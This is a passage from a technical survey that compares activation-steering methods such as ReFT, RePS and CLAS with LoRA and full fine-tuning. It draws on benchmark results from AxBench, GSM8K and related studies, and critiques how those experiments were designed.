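The experiments above all used narrow training data, which may be why the updates were so simple. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, and others gave bad advice or played a guessing game. The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens.

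These average differences revealed the training topic. When the researchers converted them into tokens, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to it. When they added one of the differences to a model that had learned risky financial advice, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with lines about high-growth stocks.

The researchers then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained to do. With five questions to the models, the agent identified the broad purpose in 91% of cases. An agent without the activation differences did so in 39% of cases with 50 questions.

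Minder and colleagues also tested the shift's effect in three models fine-tuned on false facts by replacing the part of each activation along this direction with its value in the original model. This worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data in all three models and improved predictions on ordinary text in two of them. They conclude that the fixed shift is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by always making text about baking more likely.

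Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the shift, even at one ordinary text for every ten training examples. With equal amounts, the agent could no longer reliably identify the topic. In some models, the ordinary text also made the training less effective at teaching the intended false facts. Broad training, like that used to turn a model into a chat assistant, left little or no detectable trace. A fixed vector may therefore describe a fine-tune on one topic well, but not training that teaches many different things.

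### What training finds

The equivalence concerns which changes a method can express, not which of them training will find or how much data that takes. For example, Soligo and colleagues found that a linear representation also exists for narrow behaviour, such as giving bad medical advice without becoming malicious elsewhere. Ordinary fine-tuning could learn this but tends to learn general misalignment instead, which achieves a lower loss and is more stable. To get the narrow version, they had to add a loss term based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

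Adila and colleagues also found that weight updates and activation edits can learn the same thing when trained together. At the start of training, the edit grows in proportion to $EY^\top$ and the weight update in proportion to $EF^\top$, where $E$ holds the remaining errors, $Y$ the block's outputs and $F$ the MLP's inner activations. Both therefore depend on the same errors. In a Llama model, the 50 strongest output directions of the two updates nearly coincided at the three layers they examined. Training did not use the extra expressive power of the combination until the researchers forced the edit to stay perpendicular to the weight update.

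Different vectors can also have the same effect. Wang, Engels and colleagues compared their trained vectors for the function task with a computed vector, the average activation for the real function minus the activation for its code name. Both kinds worked in early layers, but they pointed in very different directions. Retraining from other random starting values produced different vectors each time. A low cosine similarity between a computed vector and a fine-tune is therefore weak evidence that they do different things.

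Copying a fine-tuned model's activations does not necessarily give the best edit. Adila and Cooper fitted a linear edit to the differences between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's. The edited model's output probabilities were about as far from the fine-tuned model's as ReFT's were, or slightly further, even though ReFT was not trained to match those differences.

Methods of getting a vector require different amounts of training, even when the vectors work equally well. Difference in means requires none, whereas Sinii and colleagues trained their vectors with reinforcement learning on thousands of problems. Extracting a vector from a fine-tuned model saves storage but not training, because the model has to be fine-tuned first.

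## Experiments on tasks with right answers

The theory shows which changes each method can make, but only experiments show how well each method learns a change from data. Questions with known answers are the simplest to use because a program can usually score them without a human or another model. They measure whether the wanted behaviour appears and whether it appears on new inputs, which are two of the four tests of control.

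### The original ReFT results

The 2024 paper *ReFT* compared LoReFT and DiReFT with weight-based methods on eight sets of multiple-choice commonsense questions. The researchers trained each model on about 170,000 examples from all eight sets, and the model had to name the right option without writing out any reasoning. On LLaMA-7B, LoReFT averaged 80.2% accuracy with trained parameters equal to 0.031% of the model's total. LoRA averaged 74.7% with 0.826%, about 27 times as many. LoReFT also came first on the other three models tested.

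The size of LoReFT's lead depends on the method it is compared with and on one task. On LLaMA-7B, LoReFT led LoRA by 5.5 points but led DoRA, which scored 78.1%, by 2.1. On Llama-3 8B, LoReFT scored 86.6%, DoRA 85.2% and LoRA 80.8%. About a third of the lead over LoRA on LLaMA-7B came from HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, where LoReFT scored 93.1% and LoRA 78.1%.

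LoReFT did worse than LoRA on arithmetic tasks, where the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. On LLaMA-7B, LoReFT averaged 42.6% against LoRA's 46.9%, and it scored 26.0% against 37.5% on GSM8K. The gap in the averages was smaller on the 13-billion-parameter model (49.6% against 51.1%). *ReFT* suggests that this may be because LoReFT edits only the prompt, so its effect weakens as the answer gets longer, or because these tasks are harder.

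The researchers ran their methods three times on these tasks but took the baseline scores from earlier papers, so differences in tuning may account for part of each gap. These differences could favor either the researchers' methods or the baselines. They chose LoReFT's settings on separate development data, and they criticize much PEFT research for tuning directly on the test questions, which would inflate the baseline scores.

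Two other experiments in the paper also took their baseline results from earlier work. On GLUE, LoReFT and LoRA scored almost the same (88.2 and 88.1 on RoBERTa-large). When Llama-2 7B was instruction-tuned with LoReFT, GPT-4 rated its answers better than those of an older OpenAI model 85.6% of the time, compared with 81.5% for LoRA and 80.9% for full fine-tuning.

### A retest on newer models

Adila and colleagues, whose theory led them to edit the residual stream after every block, ran all the methods themselves. They used four models and six tasks:

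- BoolQ, yes-or-no questions about a passage
- Winogrande, sentences with a gap and two possible fillers
- ARC-Challenge, multiple-choice science questions
- GSM8K
- AQuA, multiple-choice algebra problems
- ListOps, long nested calculations on lists of numbers

They chose each learning rate from five candidates on validation data and averaged five runs, except for full fine-tuning, which they ran once. LoRA, ReFT and the main version of their post-block edit all had rank 8, and ReFT acted at every layer. LoFiT and JoLA are smaller trained edits. The table shows average accuracy over the six tasks, in percent.

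| Method | Trained parameters (% of model) | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100 | 56.9 | 50.8 | 73.6 | 69.6 |
| LoRA | 0.26–0.45 | 54.8 | 49.1 | 74.5 | 69.7 |
| ReFT | 0.02–0.04 | 50.3 | 40.0 | 68.9 | 66.9 |
| Post-block edit, rank 8 | 0.02–0.04 | 56.7 | 50.1 | 72.7 | about 70 |
| Post-block edit, rank 1 | 0.003–0.005 | 54.0 | 49.3 | 71.2 | 68.7 |
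| One trained vector per layer | 0.001–0.003 | 54.3 | 46.1 | 70.3 | 68.2 |
| JoLA | 0.003–0.007 | 51.0 | 45.3 | 70.1 | 60.9 |
| LoFiT | 0.001–0.003 | 50.6 | 46.3 | 71.3 | 60.7 |

Adila and colleagues report that ReFT fell 2.8 to 10.9 points below full fine-tuning, depending on the model, while LoRA ranged from 2.2 points below to 0.8 above. The post-block edit stayed within 0.9 points of full fine-tuning. A few of the reported gaps do not match the task scores, so the table uses averages calculated from those scores and differs slightly from the figures given here.

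The results do not support the further claim in the paper's abstract that the post-block edit consistently outperforms LoRA. On Qwen3-4B, LoRA was ahead on all six tasks. On Gemma, LoRA led on four, and the edit had the higher average only because of ListOps, where it scored 65.2% and LoRA 53.6%. Without that task, LoRA would have led by about one point. LoRA's ListOps scores on Gemma varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 9.3 points. The edit's clearest win was on Llama-3.2-1B, where it beat LoRA on ListOps by 5.4 points and both methods gave stable results. Overall, the edit roughly matched LoRA with less than a tenth of the parameters, which is still notable.

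ReFT's shortfalls followed a different pattern from those in the original study. On GSM8K, ReFT matched LoRA on two of the four models. On Qwen, its largest shortfalls were on ListOps and Winogrande, where it scored 64.9% against 83.0% for full fine-tuning. Winogrande answers are very short, so an edit that fades during long answers cannot explain the low score there.

### Which tokens the edit changes

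In the retest, ReFT edited either the last token of the prompt or its first and last seven tokens, while the formula for the post-block edit applies to every token. In the main comparison, the post-block edit was linear, which makes it DiReFT without a bias. Both methods are therefore trained low-rank edits, so the gap between their results is evidence about how to design such edits and does not show that editing activations is worse than changing weights.

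In *PreFT*, Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues (2026), four of whom had also worked on the original ReFT study, compared applying the change to every token with applying it only to the prompt. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K at rank 8. With example answers as training data, DiReFT scored 57.2% at every token and 47.7% on the prompt alone. With reinforcement learning, it scored 66.9% and 60.1%. LoRA also did worse when restricted to the prompt, falling from 60.8% to 56.1% with example answers.

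The researchers also tested whether the effect of a prompt-only edit fades. They trained a model to write texts of a requested length and expected it to drift back to its original behaviour in long texts. With LoRA on the prompt alone, it did not. With DiReFT, the model wrote far too much, and on most requests for 2,000 words or more it reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens. Raising DiReFT's rank from 16 to 128 did not help. DiReFT does fail when it edits only the prompt, but a simple fading of the edit's effect does not describe this failure well.

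The starting values may also have worsened ReFT's results. LoRA leaves the model unchanged at first, but the original version of ReFT starts with a random edit that early training has to correct. After Lanpouthakoun and colleagues changed the starting values and the scaling of the edit, LoReFT improved steadily with rank, which it had not done before. If Adila and colleagues kept the original starting values, that could explain part of ReFT's deficit in their retest.

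When both methods acted on every token and had roughly equal numbers of parameters, neither was clearly better. After general instruction tuning on Llama-3.1-8B, DiReFT averaged 52.7% on three benchmarks and LoRA 49.6%. On a one-billion-parameter model, they scored 17.5% and 17.7%. With reinforcement learning on the larger model, they scored about the same on GSM8K (66.9% and 67.0%), DiReFT led on MATH (17.6% to 14.9%), and LoRA led on the programming test HumanEval (37.2% to 28.1%). Small gaps in this study mean little, because the paper reports both 53.5% and 73.3% for what appears to be the same condition, rank-8 LoRA with reinforcement learning on GSM8K.

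Hsu and colleagues also found that neither LoRA nor DiReFT was consistently better. They set each method to rank 1, applied it at every token and gave it only ten example answers per task. Their ten tasks mixed mathematics, general knowledge, coding and translation with looser goals such as positive sentiment, and a language model scored some of the answers. LoRA beat DiReFT on Qwen2.5-7B (78.8% to 76.8%) and Llama-3.1-8B (82.9% to 73.7%), but DiReFT beat LoRA on Llama-3.1-70B (84.9% to 77.9%) and Llama-3.2-1B (65.1% to 62.4%).

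In the same experiment, vectors computed from a probe and added at one fixed strength scored below LoRA on all four models and below DiReFT on three. The gap was largest on complicated tasks. CLAS, which keeps the computed direction but trains a function to set its strength, averaged 76.0% on GSM8K across the models, while the fixed strength averaged 42.0%. On positive sentiment the two were almost equal, at 87.5% and 86.0%. A fixed strength may be enough to change the tone of an answer, but solving a problem seems to need an edit that varies from token to token. CLAS also beat both fine-tuning methods on three of the four models, although it had the advantage of 50 to 200 additional labelled prompts for finding each direction.

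None of these studies repeats the 2024 commonsense experiment, so they don't show whether LoReFT would still outperform LoRA if the same researchers tuned both methods equally well on the same data.

### Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

Adila and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 52,000 instructions with answers. They scored it with AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge model picks its answers over GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusted for length. This test has no right answers, but it shows whether the results carry over to ordinary requests. Full fine-tuning won 11.5% of comparisons, the nonlinear version of the post-block edit 11.3%, the linear version 11.0% and LoRA at rank 8 10.5%. Each figure has a standard error of about half a point, so the nonlinear edit's lead of 0.8 points over LoRA is only a little more than one standard error of the difference.

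ReFT at rank 16 in every layer won 11.0%, the same as the linear post-block edit. Its published set-up, rank 4 in four layers, won 9.5%. LoRA won 9.6% at rank 16, less than at rank 8, so more parameters did not reliably help.

The reinforcement-learning result is clearer. On GSM8K, a small DeepSeek reasoning model reached 84.7% with the nonlinear post-block edit, 84.3% with the linear one and 81.5% with LoRA. These are averages over three runs, with standard deviations between 0.5 and 0.8 points. The edit trained a number of parameters equal to 0.04% of the model's total, compared with 0.52% for LoRA. Adila and colleagues did not include ReFT or full fine-tuning in this experiment.

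The model scored only 10.2% before training, which is surprisingly low for a model already trained to reason. The researchers limited answers to about 1,000 tokens, so learning to finish within that limit may account for much of the gain. The two methods' results still differ, but the difference may come more from this than from mathematical skill.

In the retest, supervised full fine-tuning brought Llama-3.1-8B to only 44.0% on GSM8K, while Lanpouthakoun and colleagues reached 66.9% with DiReFT and reinforcement learning. The retest's mathematics scores therefore show how well each method works when training on example solutions, rather than the highest score each model can reach.

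### Single vectors and other tiny edits

Adila and colleagues also tested edits with roughly 6 to 20 times fewer parameters than ReFT. LoFiT trains vectors that it adds to the outputs of attention heads. JoLA also learns where to make its edits. They compared LoFiT and JoLA with a rank-1 post-block edit and with one trained vector per layer.

On Llama-3.1-8B, LoFiT and JoLA scored 48.7% and 50.3% on Winogrande, where guessing gives 50%. Full fine-tuning scored 86.4%. Training one vector per layer scored 86.6% with about as many parameters as LoFiT, so the small number of parameters can't explain the low scores. Training may have failed, since LoFiT reached 77.8% on the same task with the smaller Qwen model. The low Winogrande score accounts for about 6 points of LoFiT's 9-point average deficit on Llama-3.1-8B, so that average is a poor guide to its accuracy on the other tasks.

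LoFiT scored 71.3% on Qwen3-4B, against 71.2% for the rank-1 edit, and slightly outscored the single vectors on Gemma, although the paper describes its own tiny edits as the best on average across all the models.

How far the single vectors fell short of full fine-tuning depended on the task. On Qwen, they matched it on GSM8K (37.1% against 37.0%) but scored 65.3% on ListOps, where full fine-tuning scored 77.1%. The rank-1 edit, whose strength can vary with the input, did no better on ListOps (63.6%), but the rank-8 edit reached 74.0%. ListOps seems to need changes in several directions, at least on this model. Sinii and colleagues, whose trained vectors did well on mathematics, likewise caution that other tasks may need more capacity than a vector has.

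### Training weights and activations together

If weight updates and activation edits have different strengths, training both might beat either one. Adila and colleagues call this joint adaptation and tested it with a rank-8 LoRA and a rank-64 post-block edit. To stop the two from learning the same directions, the researchers kept the edit perpendicular to LoRA's update:

$$W_2 \leftarrow (I - VV^\top)\,W_2$$

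$W_2$ is the matrix that writes the edit into the residual stream, and the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span LoRA's possible outputs. The operation removes the part of the edit that LoRA could already produce.

Constrained joint training beat free joint training in seven of nine combinations of model and task. But it beat the best single adapter in only four combinations, tied in one and lost in four. Its largest lead over the single adapter was 0.6 points, which is comparable to the variation between runs.

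The paper's introduction mentions gains of up to 3.8 points, which matches the result for Llama-3.2-1B on BoolQ. Joint training scored 88.5% there, and rank-8 LoRA scored 84.7%. Rank-16 LoRA, which has slightly more parameters than the combination, scored 88.4%, so a larger LoRA alone achieved nearly all of the gain.

In *HEFT*, Hill (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on BoolQ with LoRA, merged the adapter into the weights, and then trained a rank-4 LoReFT edit at layer 15.

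| Training | Accuracy (%) | Time (hours:minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| LoReFT, 20 passes over the data | 83.36 | 2:19 |
| LoRA, 20 passes | 85.05 | 6:52 |
| LoRA then LoReFT, 3 passes each | 85.17 | 1:23 |
| LoRA then LoReFT, 20 passes each | 85.47 | 9:11 |

The short combination beat LoRA by only 0.12 points, or about four of the 3,270 test questions, though Hill describes the result as a profound synergy. He reports no repeated runs and did not test LoRA alone for three passes, which would have taken about an hour. LoRA may already have reached 85% by then, in which case the LoReFT stage added almost nothing. The experiment does show that 20 passes were unnecessary.

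### Why parameter counts are a poor measure of efficiency

Hill's results also show that the number of trained parameters is a poor predictor of training time. A rank-8 LoRA on every linear layer in the blocks of Llama-2-7B has about 20 million parameters, roughly 600 times as many as the 33,000 or so in his LoReFT edit, but it took only about three times as long to train. Both methods run the whole frozen model on every example. Part of LoReFT's time saving probably came from the position of the edit, since backpropagation could stop at layer 15 instead of continuing to the first layer.

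Ostermann and colleagues rate LoReFT's training compute as comparable to that of other PEFT methods, even though it trains far fewer parameters. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues similarly argue that when a model serves many users, its speed depends on when it applies a change, so accuracy per parameter is the wrong target.

The parameter count also depends on choices that have little to do with how well a method learns, such as how many matrices LoRA adapts. Adila and colleagues gave LoRA more parameters because its accuracy drops at lower ranks. That is a fair reason, but comparing the methods at only one size each does not show how accuracy changes with size. In their experiments, doubling LoRA's rank raised its BoolQ score on Llama-3.2-1B by 3.7 points and lowered its AlpacaEval score on Llama-3.1-8B by 0.9.

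Parameter counts also don't measure the human work needed to obtain answers to learn from. This work can differ greatly between methods with the same number of parameters, and *Label-free steering* (2026) treats it as a separate quantity. The paper trains one vector per layer, as Sinii and colleagues did, but computes the reward from the model's own answers to unlabelled problems.

A matched comparison would use the same model, training examples and prompts for every method, and would let each method act on every token unless the experiment was testing the choice of tokens. *ReFT* calls for tuning every method with equal compute or time, and for making no choices based on the test questions. Equal tuning time matters because an engineer using ReFT must choose layers and token positions in addition to the other settings. Each method would also need to be tested at several sizes and run several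 times, including full fine-tuning, which Adila and colleagues ran only once.

Results would then list accuracy beside measured time and memory. *Amortizing Exact Orthogonality* (2026), a study of another fine-tuning method, comes close to this format. On eight commonsense tasks with Qwen3.5-9B, it reports that LoRA trained 12.19 million parameters in 140 minutes and averaged 87.24%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points over five runs. LoRA-XS, a variant of LoRA, trained 11.18 million parameters in 134 minutes and averaged 87.57%, with a standard deviation of 0.09. Such figures for LoReFT and the post-block edit would show how much time and memory their small parameter counts save.

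## Experiments on open-ended behaviour

Many changes that users want, such as a warmer tone or more attention to a certain topic, have no right answer that a program can check. Researchers therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's outputs. Wu and colleagues released the AxBench benchmark in January 2025, and researchers have since reported AxBench scores for several newer steering methods, so its results show how the gap between steering and LoRA has changed.

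### How AxBench scores an answer

AxBench tests whether a method can make a model work a given concept into its answers to unrelated requests. It has 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. Each concept is a short description that a language model had already written to label a feature of a public SAE at that layer, such as "terms related to online gambling and casinos". Each concept has 144 training examples, half of them answers that contain the concept and half ordinary answers.

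The model then answers ten new instructions per concept under each method. For steering methods, it answers them at several strengths. Five of the instructions are used to choose the strength and the other five to compute the score, so a method's result at one layer is based on 2,500 answers, five for each of 500 concepts.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The total is the harmonic mean:

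$$S = \frac{3}{\frac1c + \frac1i + \frac1f}, \qquad S = 0 \text{ if any score is } 0$$

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give examples of scored answers from their own run of the benchmark. When they steered a model towards China and asked it for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, it wrote a guide to Beijing. The judge gave this answer 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for the instruction, so its overall score was 0, although the ordinary average is 1. When they steered the model towards alcohol and asked for "good evening" in French, it answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about heavy drinking. That answer got 2, 2 and 1, for an overall score of 1.5.

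An answer with no zero on any of the three criteria scores at least 1, because three ones give a score of 1. A method's average therefore mostly measures how often it avoids a zero, and much less how finely a user can adjust the concept. An average of 0.165, for example, means that at least 83% of the answers scored zero on at least one criterion.

### The original results

The table shows the scores for layer 20 of each model and the average over all four layers. GPT-4o-mini wrote the prompts by turning each concept into an instruction for the model.

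| Method | Kind | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trained low-rank edit | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | Weight update | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | Weight update | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trained vector | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Computed vector | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
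| SAE feature | Computed vector | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.165 |

Wu and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning steers better depends on counting LoReFT as fine-tuning. If LoReFT counts as steering, the best steering method beats LoRA by 0.126. Either way, the largest gap in the table is between methods that train on the model's output and methods that compute a vector without such training. For example, ReFT-r1 and difference in means both add one fixed vector at one layer, but ReFT-r1, which is trained on the model's output, scored more than twice as high.

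Full fine-tuning is hard to place in this ranking. The researchers ran it only on the 2B model and only for 20 concepts, so its score comes from about 100 answers.

ReFT-r1 is a rank-1 method that Wu and colleagues designed to detect a concept as well as steer with it. A single trained vector $w$ does both jobs. During training, it measures each token's activation and adds itself in proportion to the $k$ largest measurements in the text:

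$$a_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_j \cdot w), \qquad h_i \leftarrow h_i + \Big(\frac1k\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} a_j\Big)\,w$$

The loss is the language-modelling loss plus a penalty on the measurements outside the top $k$, which pushes the vector to respond only to tokens that carry the concept. To steer, the engineer adds $w$ at a fixed strength, as with any other steering vector.

The choice of layer put ReFT-r1 at a disadvantage. It was restricted to the layer that supplied the concepts, whereas LoRA and LoReFT acted at four layers in every case. On the 9B model, ReFT-r1's score fell from 0.630 at layer 20 to 0.401 at layer 31, while LoReFT's barely changed (0.777 and 0.764). An engineer would choose the better layer, and at the earlier layer of each model ReFT-r1 scored 0.633 and 0.630, slightly above LoRA's overall average.

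### Criticisms of the benchmark

Many AxBench concepts concern particular words or narrow topics, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Computed vectors, which did poorly on AxBench, may do better on broad traits. In tests by Xu and colleagues, a simple difference vector controlled personality as well as a prompt did, but it failed when the answer had to contain a set expression. *Steer Like the LLM* reports mixed results for three persona traits, with strengths adjusted so that every method's answers were equally coherent. On Llama-3.1-8B, a trained vector scored 88.4 out of 100 for the traits and a difference in means scored 49.8. On Qwen2.5-7B, the difference in means scored higher, at 74.8 against 69.5 for the trained vector.

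The original models were also small. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extended the tests to Gemma-3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters, where trained vectors did much better than LoRA. But these models belong to the same family as the original two. A 2025 survey, *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, recommends benchmarks with several models, more varied concepts and results at different steering strengths.

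The reliance on one judge is a more serious problem, because GPT-4o-mini also wrote the prompts and the training answers. Jørgensen and Hansen found answers that clearly contained the concept but got a zero for it, including one where a model steered towards Spain put a Spanish comment in a block of code. Because the overall score is a harmonic mean, a mistaken zero for the concept makes the whole score zero. In a small trial, Danish students scored some answers higher than the judge did, but there was no clear sign that the judge favored one method over another. Wu, Yu and colleagues repeated identical runs and found that the best scores differed by at most 0.05, which suggests that noise is small but doesn't rule out consistent errors by the judge.

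The training answers were written under instructions to include the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent". But the judge rewards fluency and relevance, so a method can lose points for reproducing its training data faithfully.

Finally, steering methods used a strength chosen separately for each concept, while LoRA used the strength it was trained at. This favored steering, so it can't explain why most steering methods lost. Wu, Yu and colleagues later gave LoRA an adjustable strength too. With the ordinary language-modelling loss, LoRA's average rose only from 0.615 to 0.640, and other training settings had also changed.

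### Training on preferences

The first major attempt to close the gap changed the training objective. Wu, Yu and colleagues suspected that predicting example answers was a poor way to train an edit for a chat model, since such models owe much of their behaviour to preference training. Their method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), uses pairs of answers to the same instruction. One answer, $y^c$, contains the concept, and the other, $y$, is ordinary. With the edit switched on, training tries to raise

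$$\Delta^+ = \frac{\beta^+}{|y^c|}\log p(y^c \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log p(y \mid x)$$

where $|y|$ is the length of an answer in tokens. The weight $\beta^+$ depends on how unlikely the original model finds the steered answer:

$$\beta^+ = \max\big(\log p_0(y \mid x) - \log p_0(y^c \mid x),\; 1\big)$$

If the original model gives the ordinary answer a log-probability of −80 and the steered answer −120, then $\beta^+$ is 40. If the two answers are equally long, the steered answer's term has 40 times the weight of the ordinary answer's term. In such a case, training still works mostly by making the steered answer more likely, as in ordinary language modelling.

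A second term, $\Delta^-$, swaps the roles of the answers. It applies when the edit removes the concept's direction from the activations instead of adding it, and it rewards the ordinary answer. The full loss is

$$L = -\log\sigma(\Delta^+) - \log\sigma(\Delta^-)$$

BiPO, an earlier preference method for steering, measures each answer's probability relative to its probability under the original model, as DPO does. Wu, Yu and colleagues argue that this limits steering, because the desired answer may be one the original model would almost never write, such as a programming answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge.

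They trained three kinds of edit with three objectives each. They tried 72 settings for every combination on the Gemma-2 models, and they varied the strength of the edit at random during training. The table shows averages over the four original sets of concepts, followed by RePS scores for the larger models.

| Edit | BiPO | Language-modelling loss | RePS | RePS, 12B | RePS, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
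| One vector | 0.192 | 0.650 | 0.720 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 0.176 | 0.640 | 0.714 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT, rank 4 | 0.076 | 0.751 | 0.770 | 0.651 | 0.436 |

Prompting remained ahead, with scores of 0.894 on the Gemma-2 models, 1.486 on the 12B model and 1.547 on the 27B model. The 12B and 27B scores are not comparable with the Gemma-2 scores, because for the larger models the researchers used only 100 concepts, revised the data and allowed answers of up to 768 tokens instead of 128.

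This is the fairest comparison of steering and LoRA on AxBench, since both had the same search budget and an adjustable strength. It still favoured vectors in some ways. Wu, Yu and colleagues tuned all the methods on just three concepts, which they had picked using a vector trained with RePS. On the 12B and 27B models, they also searched for the best layer for the vector but kept LoRA's four layers fixed. On the 27B model, the best learning rate for LoRA with RePS was the lowest they tried, so a lower one might have worked better. They say that a fuller search might help both LoRA and LoReFT. They list no tuned settings for LoReFT on the 27B model, because the search would have taken too many runs, so its low score there is weak evidence about the method.

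Vectors trained with RePS can also suppress a concept when their strength is negative. In one test, the prompt asked for the concept and the method had to keep it out of the answer. On the 12B model, a system prompt against the concept scored 1.297 and the vector scored 1.035. In a separate test with 20 formal rules, the user told the model to ignore its system prompt, and the vector scored higher, at 0.870 against 0.427 for the system prompt. Neither test included LoRA.

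### Learning from prompts

Since prompting leads on AxBench, two other methods start from prompts. *HyperSteer* (2025) trains a hypernetwork, a network whose output is used in another network's computation. The hypernetwork takes as input a steering prompt such as "always mention baseball" and, in its best version, the main model's activations on the user's request. From these it produces a steering vector for that request. Training uses the language-modelling loss, and one hypernetwork serves many concepts.

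HyperSteer scored 0.742 on layer 20 of the 2B model and 1.091 on layer 20 of the 9B model, slightly above prompting in both cases and well above the original LoRA scores of 0.641 and 0.602. But LoRA used a small, separate edit for each concept, while HyperSteer is an additional transformer trained on many concepts together, so the comparison does not show what LoRA could do with as much training data.

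*Steer Like the LLM* trains its edits to imitate what a prompt does inside the model. The researchers add the edit in a run without the steering prompt, and gradient descent reduces the squared distance to the activations that the same answer produces with the prompt:

$$\min \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \big\lVert h_{\ell,i}^{\text{edited}} - h_{\ell,i}^{\text{prompted}} \big\rVert^2$$

Here $\ell$ runs over layers and $i$ over tokens. An edit at one layer also has to match the activations in all later layers, which discourages changes that would cause problems there. The researchers call the result a prompt steering replacement (PSR). Its strength can vary from token to token.

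They also trained every version with the ordinary language-modelling loss, and tried fixed and varying strengths at one layer and at all layers. The table shows the AxBench scores for layer 20.

| Strength | Layers edited | 2B, language modelling | 2B, imitation | 9B, language modelling | 9B, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | One | 0.504 | 0.311 | 0.633 | 0.903 |
| Varying | One | 0.618 | 0.367 | 0.667 | 0.900 |
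| Fixed | All | 0.792 | 0.783 | 0.757 | 1.053 |
| Varying | All | 0.690 | 0.871 | 0.827 | 1.120 |

The best version scored higher than prompting on both models (0.871 vs. 0.731 and 1.120 vs. 1.075) because it included the concept more reliably. On the 2B model, however, its answers were noticeably less relevant to the request.

Averaging the table's results over two of the three changes isolates the effect of the third. Editing all layers instead of one added 0.33 on the 2B model and 0.16 on the 9B model. Imitation added 0.27 on the 9B model but lost 0.07 on the 2B model. Varying the strength, which the paper presents as its main idea, added only about 0.04 on each. This may be because later layers can redistribute a steering effect of constant strength. When the researchers added trained vectors with fixed strengths at all layers, the activations in later layers came close to those of a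 prompted model, even though the vectors did not vary by token.

All the LoRA scores in this paper come from earlier publications. The highest, 0.793 and 0.631, are for LoRA trained with RePS. The researchers did not train LoRA to imitate a prompt, and LoRA was applied to four layers, while the best PSR edited every layer of the model.

The scores do seem comparable between the two research groups. The single trained vector with a fixed strength, which closely resembles ReFT-r1, scored 0.504 and 0.633, while Wu and colleagues had reported 0.509 and 0.630 for ReFT-r1. However, scores taken from earlier work don't show how much better a baseline would do if it were retrained. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026), an evaluation suite, avoids this problem by including HyperSteer, LoRA and full fine-tuning in the same set of tests.

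### Letting the strength vary

Varying the steering strength matters far more when the request is about form. *Steer Like the LLM* also tested formatting instructions that a script can check, such as writing in a certain language or layout. With a trained vector applied at a single layer, Gemma-2-9B followed 13.4% of the instructions at a fixed strength and 66.1% at a varying one. With prompting, it followed 85.7%. A layout rule may require changes at only a few points in the text, and a fixed-strength vector can't be limited to those points.

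CLAS, the method that Hsu and colleagues published in April 2026, rests on the same idea. A trained vector $s$ and a trained number $b$ set the strength of its computed direction $d$:

$$h \leftarrow h + (s \cdot h + b)\,d$$

This has the form of a rank-1 LoRA update plus a bias, except that the output direction comes from a probe. Hsu and colleagues did not run CLAS on AxBench, so its scores can't be placed beside the ones above. For the more open-ended of their own tasks, averaging over the four models gives these percentages:

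| Goal | CLAS | Same direction, fixed strength | LoRA | DiReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ornate vocabulary | 77.0 | 81.8 | 36.5 | 51.8 |
| Positive sentiment | 87.5 | 86.0 | 87.3 | 92.3 |
| Short personal summary | 64.8 | 55.8 | 45.8 | 30.3 |
| Refusing toxic requests | 94.5 | 95.0 | 95.5 | 97.0 |

For these goals, a computed direction at one fixed strength did about as well as LoRA or better, in sharp contrast to the AxBench results. LoRA had only ten example answers per task, while the steering methods also had labelled prompts for finding the direction. LoRA was reasonably tuned, since its rank matched that of CLAS and higher ranks brought no consistent gain. But CLAS is so similar in form to rank-1 LoRA that its lead probably comes more from the labelled prompts than from the form of the edit.

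Much of CLAS's advantage over fixed-strength steering comes from its trained strength. On Llama-3.1-8B, random directions averaged 24.7% across the study's eleven tasks with a fixed strength and 63.1% with a trained one. The probe's direction with a trained strength averaged 83.6%. Varying the strength is not enough by itself. DSAS, which varies the strength but never trains its probe on the model's output, scored 75.4% on this model, against 73.8% for a fixed strength. Part of CLAS's gain may also come from learning a separate strength for each layer.

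A varying strength can also steer parts of the same output in opposite directions, which a fixed one can't. Hsu and colleagues asked models to return two edited versions of a document and an exact copy, all in a structured format. They used one sentiment direction to make the first version negative and the second positive. CLAS achieved both and copied the document almost perfectly. A fixed strength pushed the whole output one way, and large values broke the format.

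### Better SAE features

SAE features did poorly on AxBench even though the concepts were the features' own labels. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that the labels were the problem, because an accurate description of the texts that activate a feature can be an inaccurate description of how the feature affects the output.

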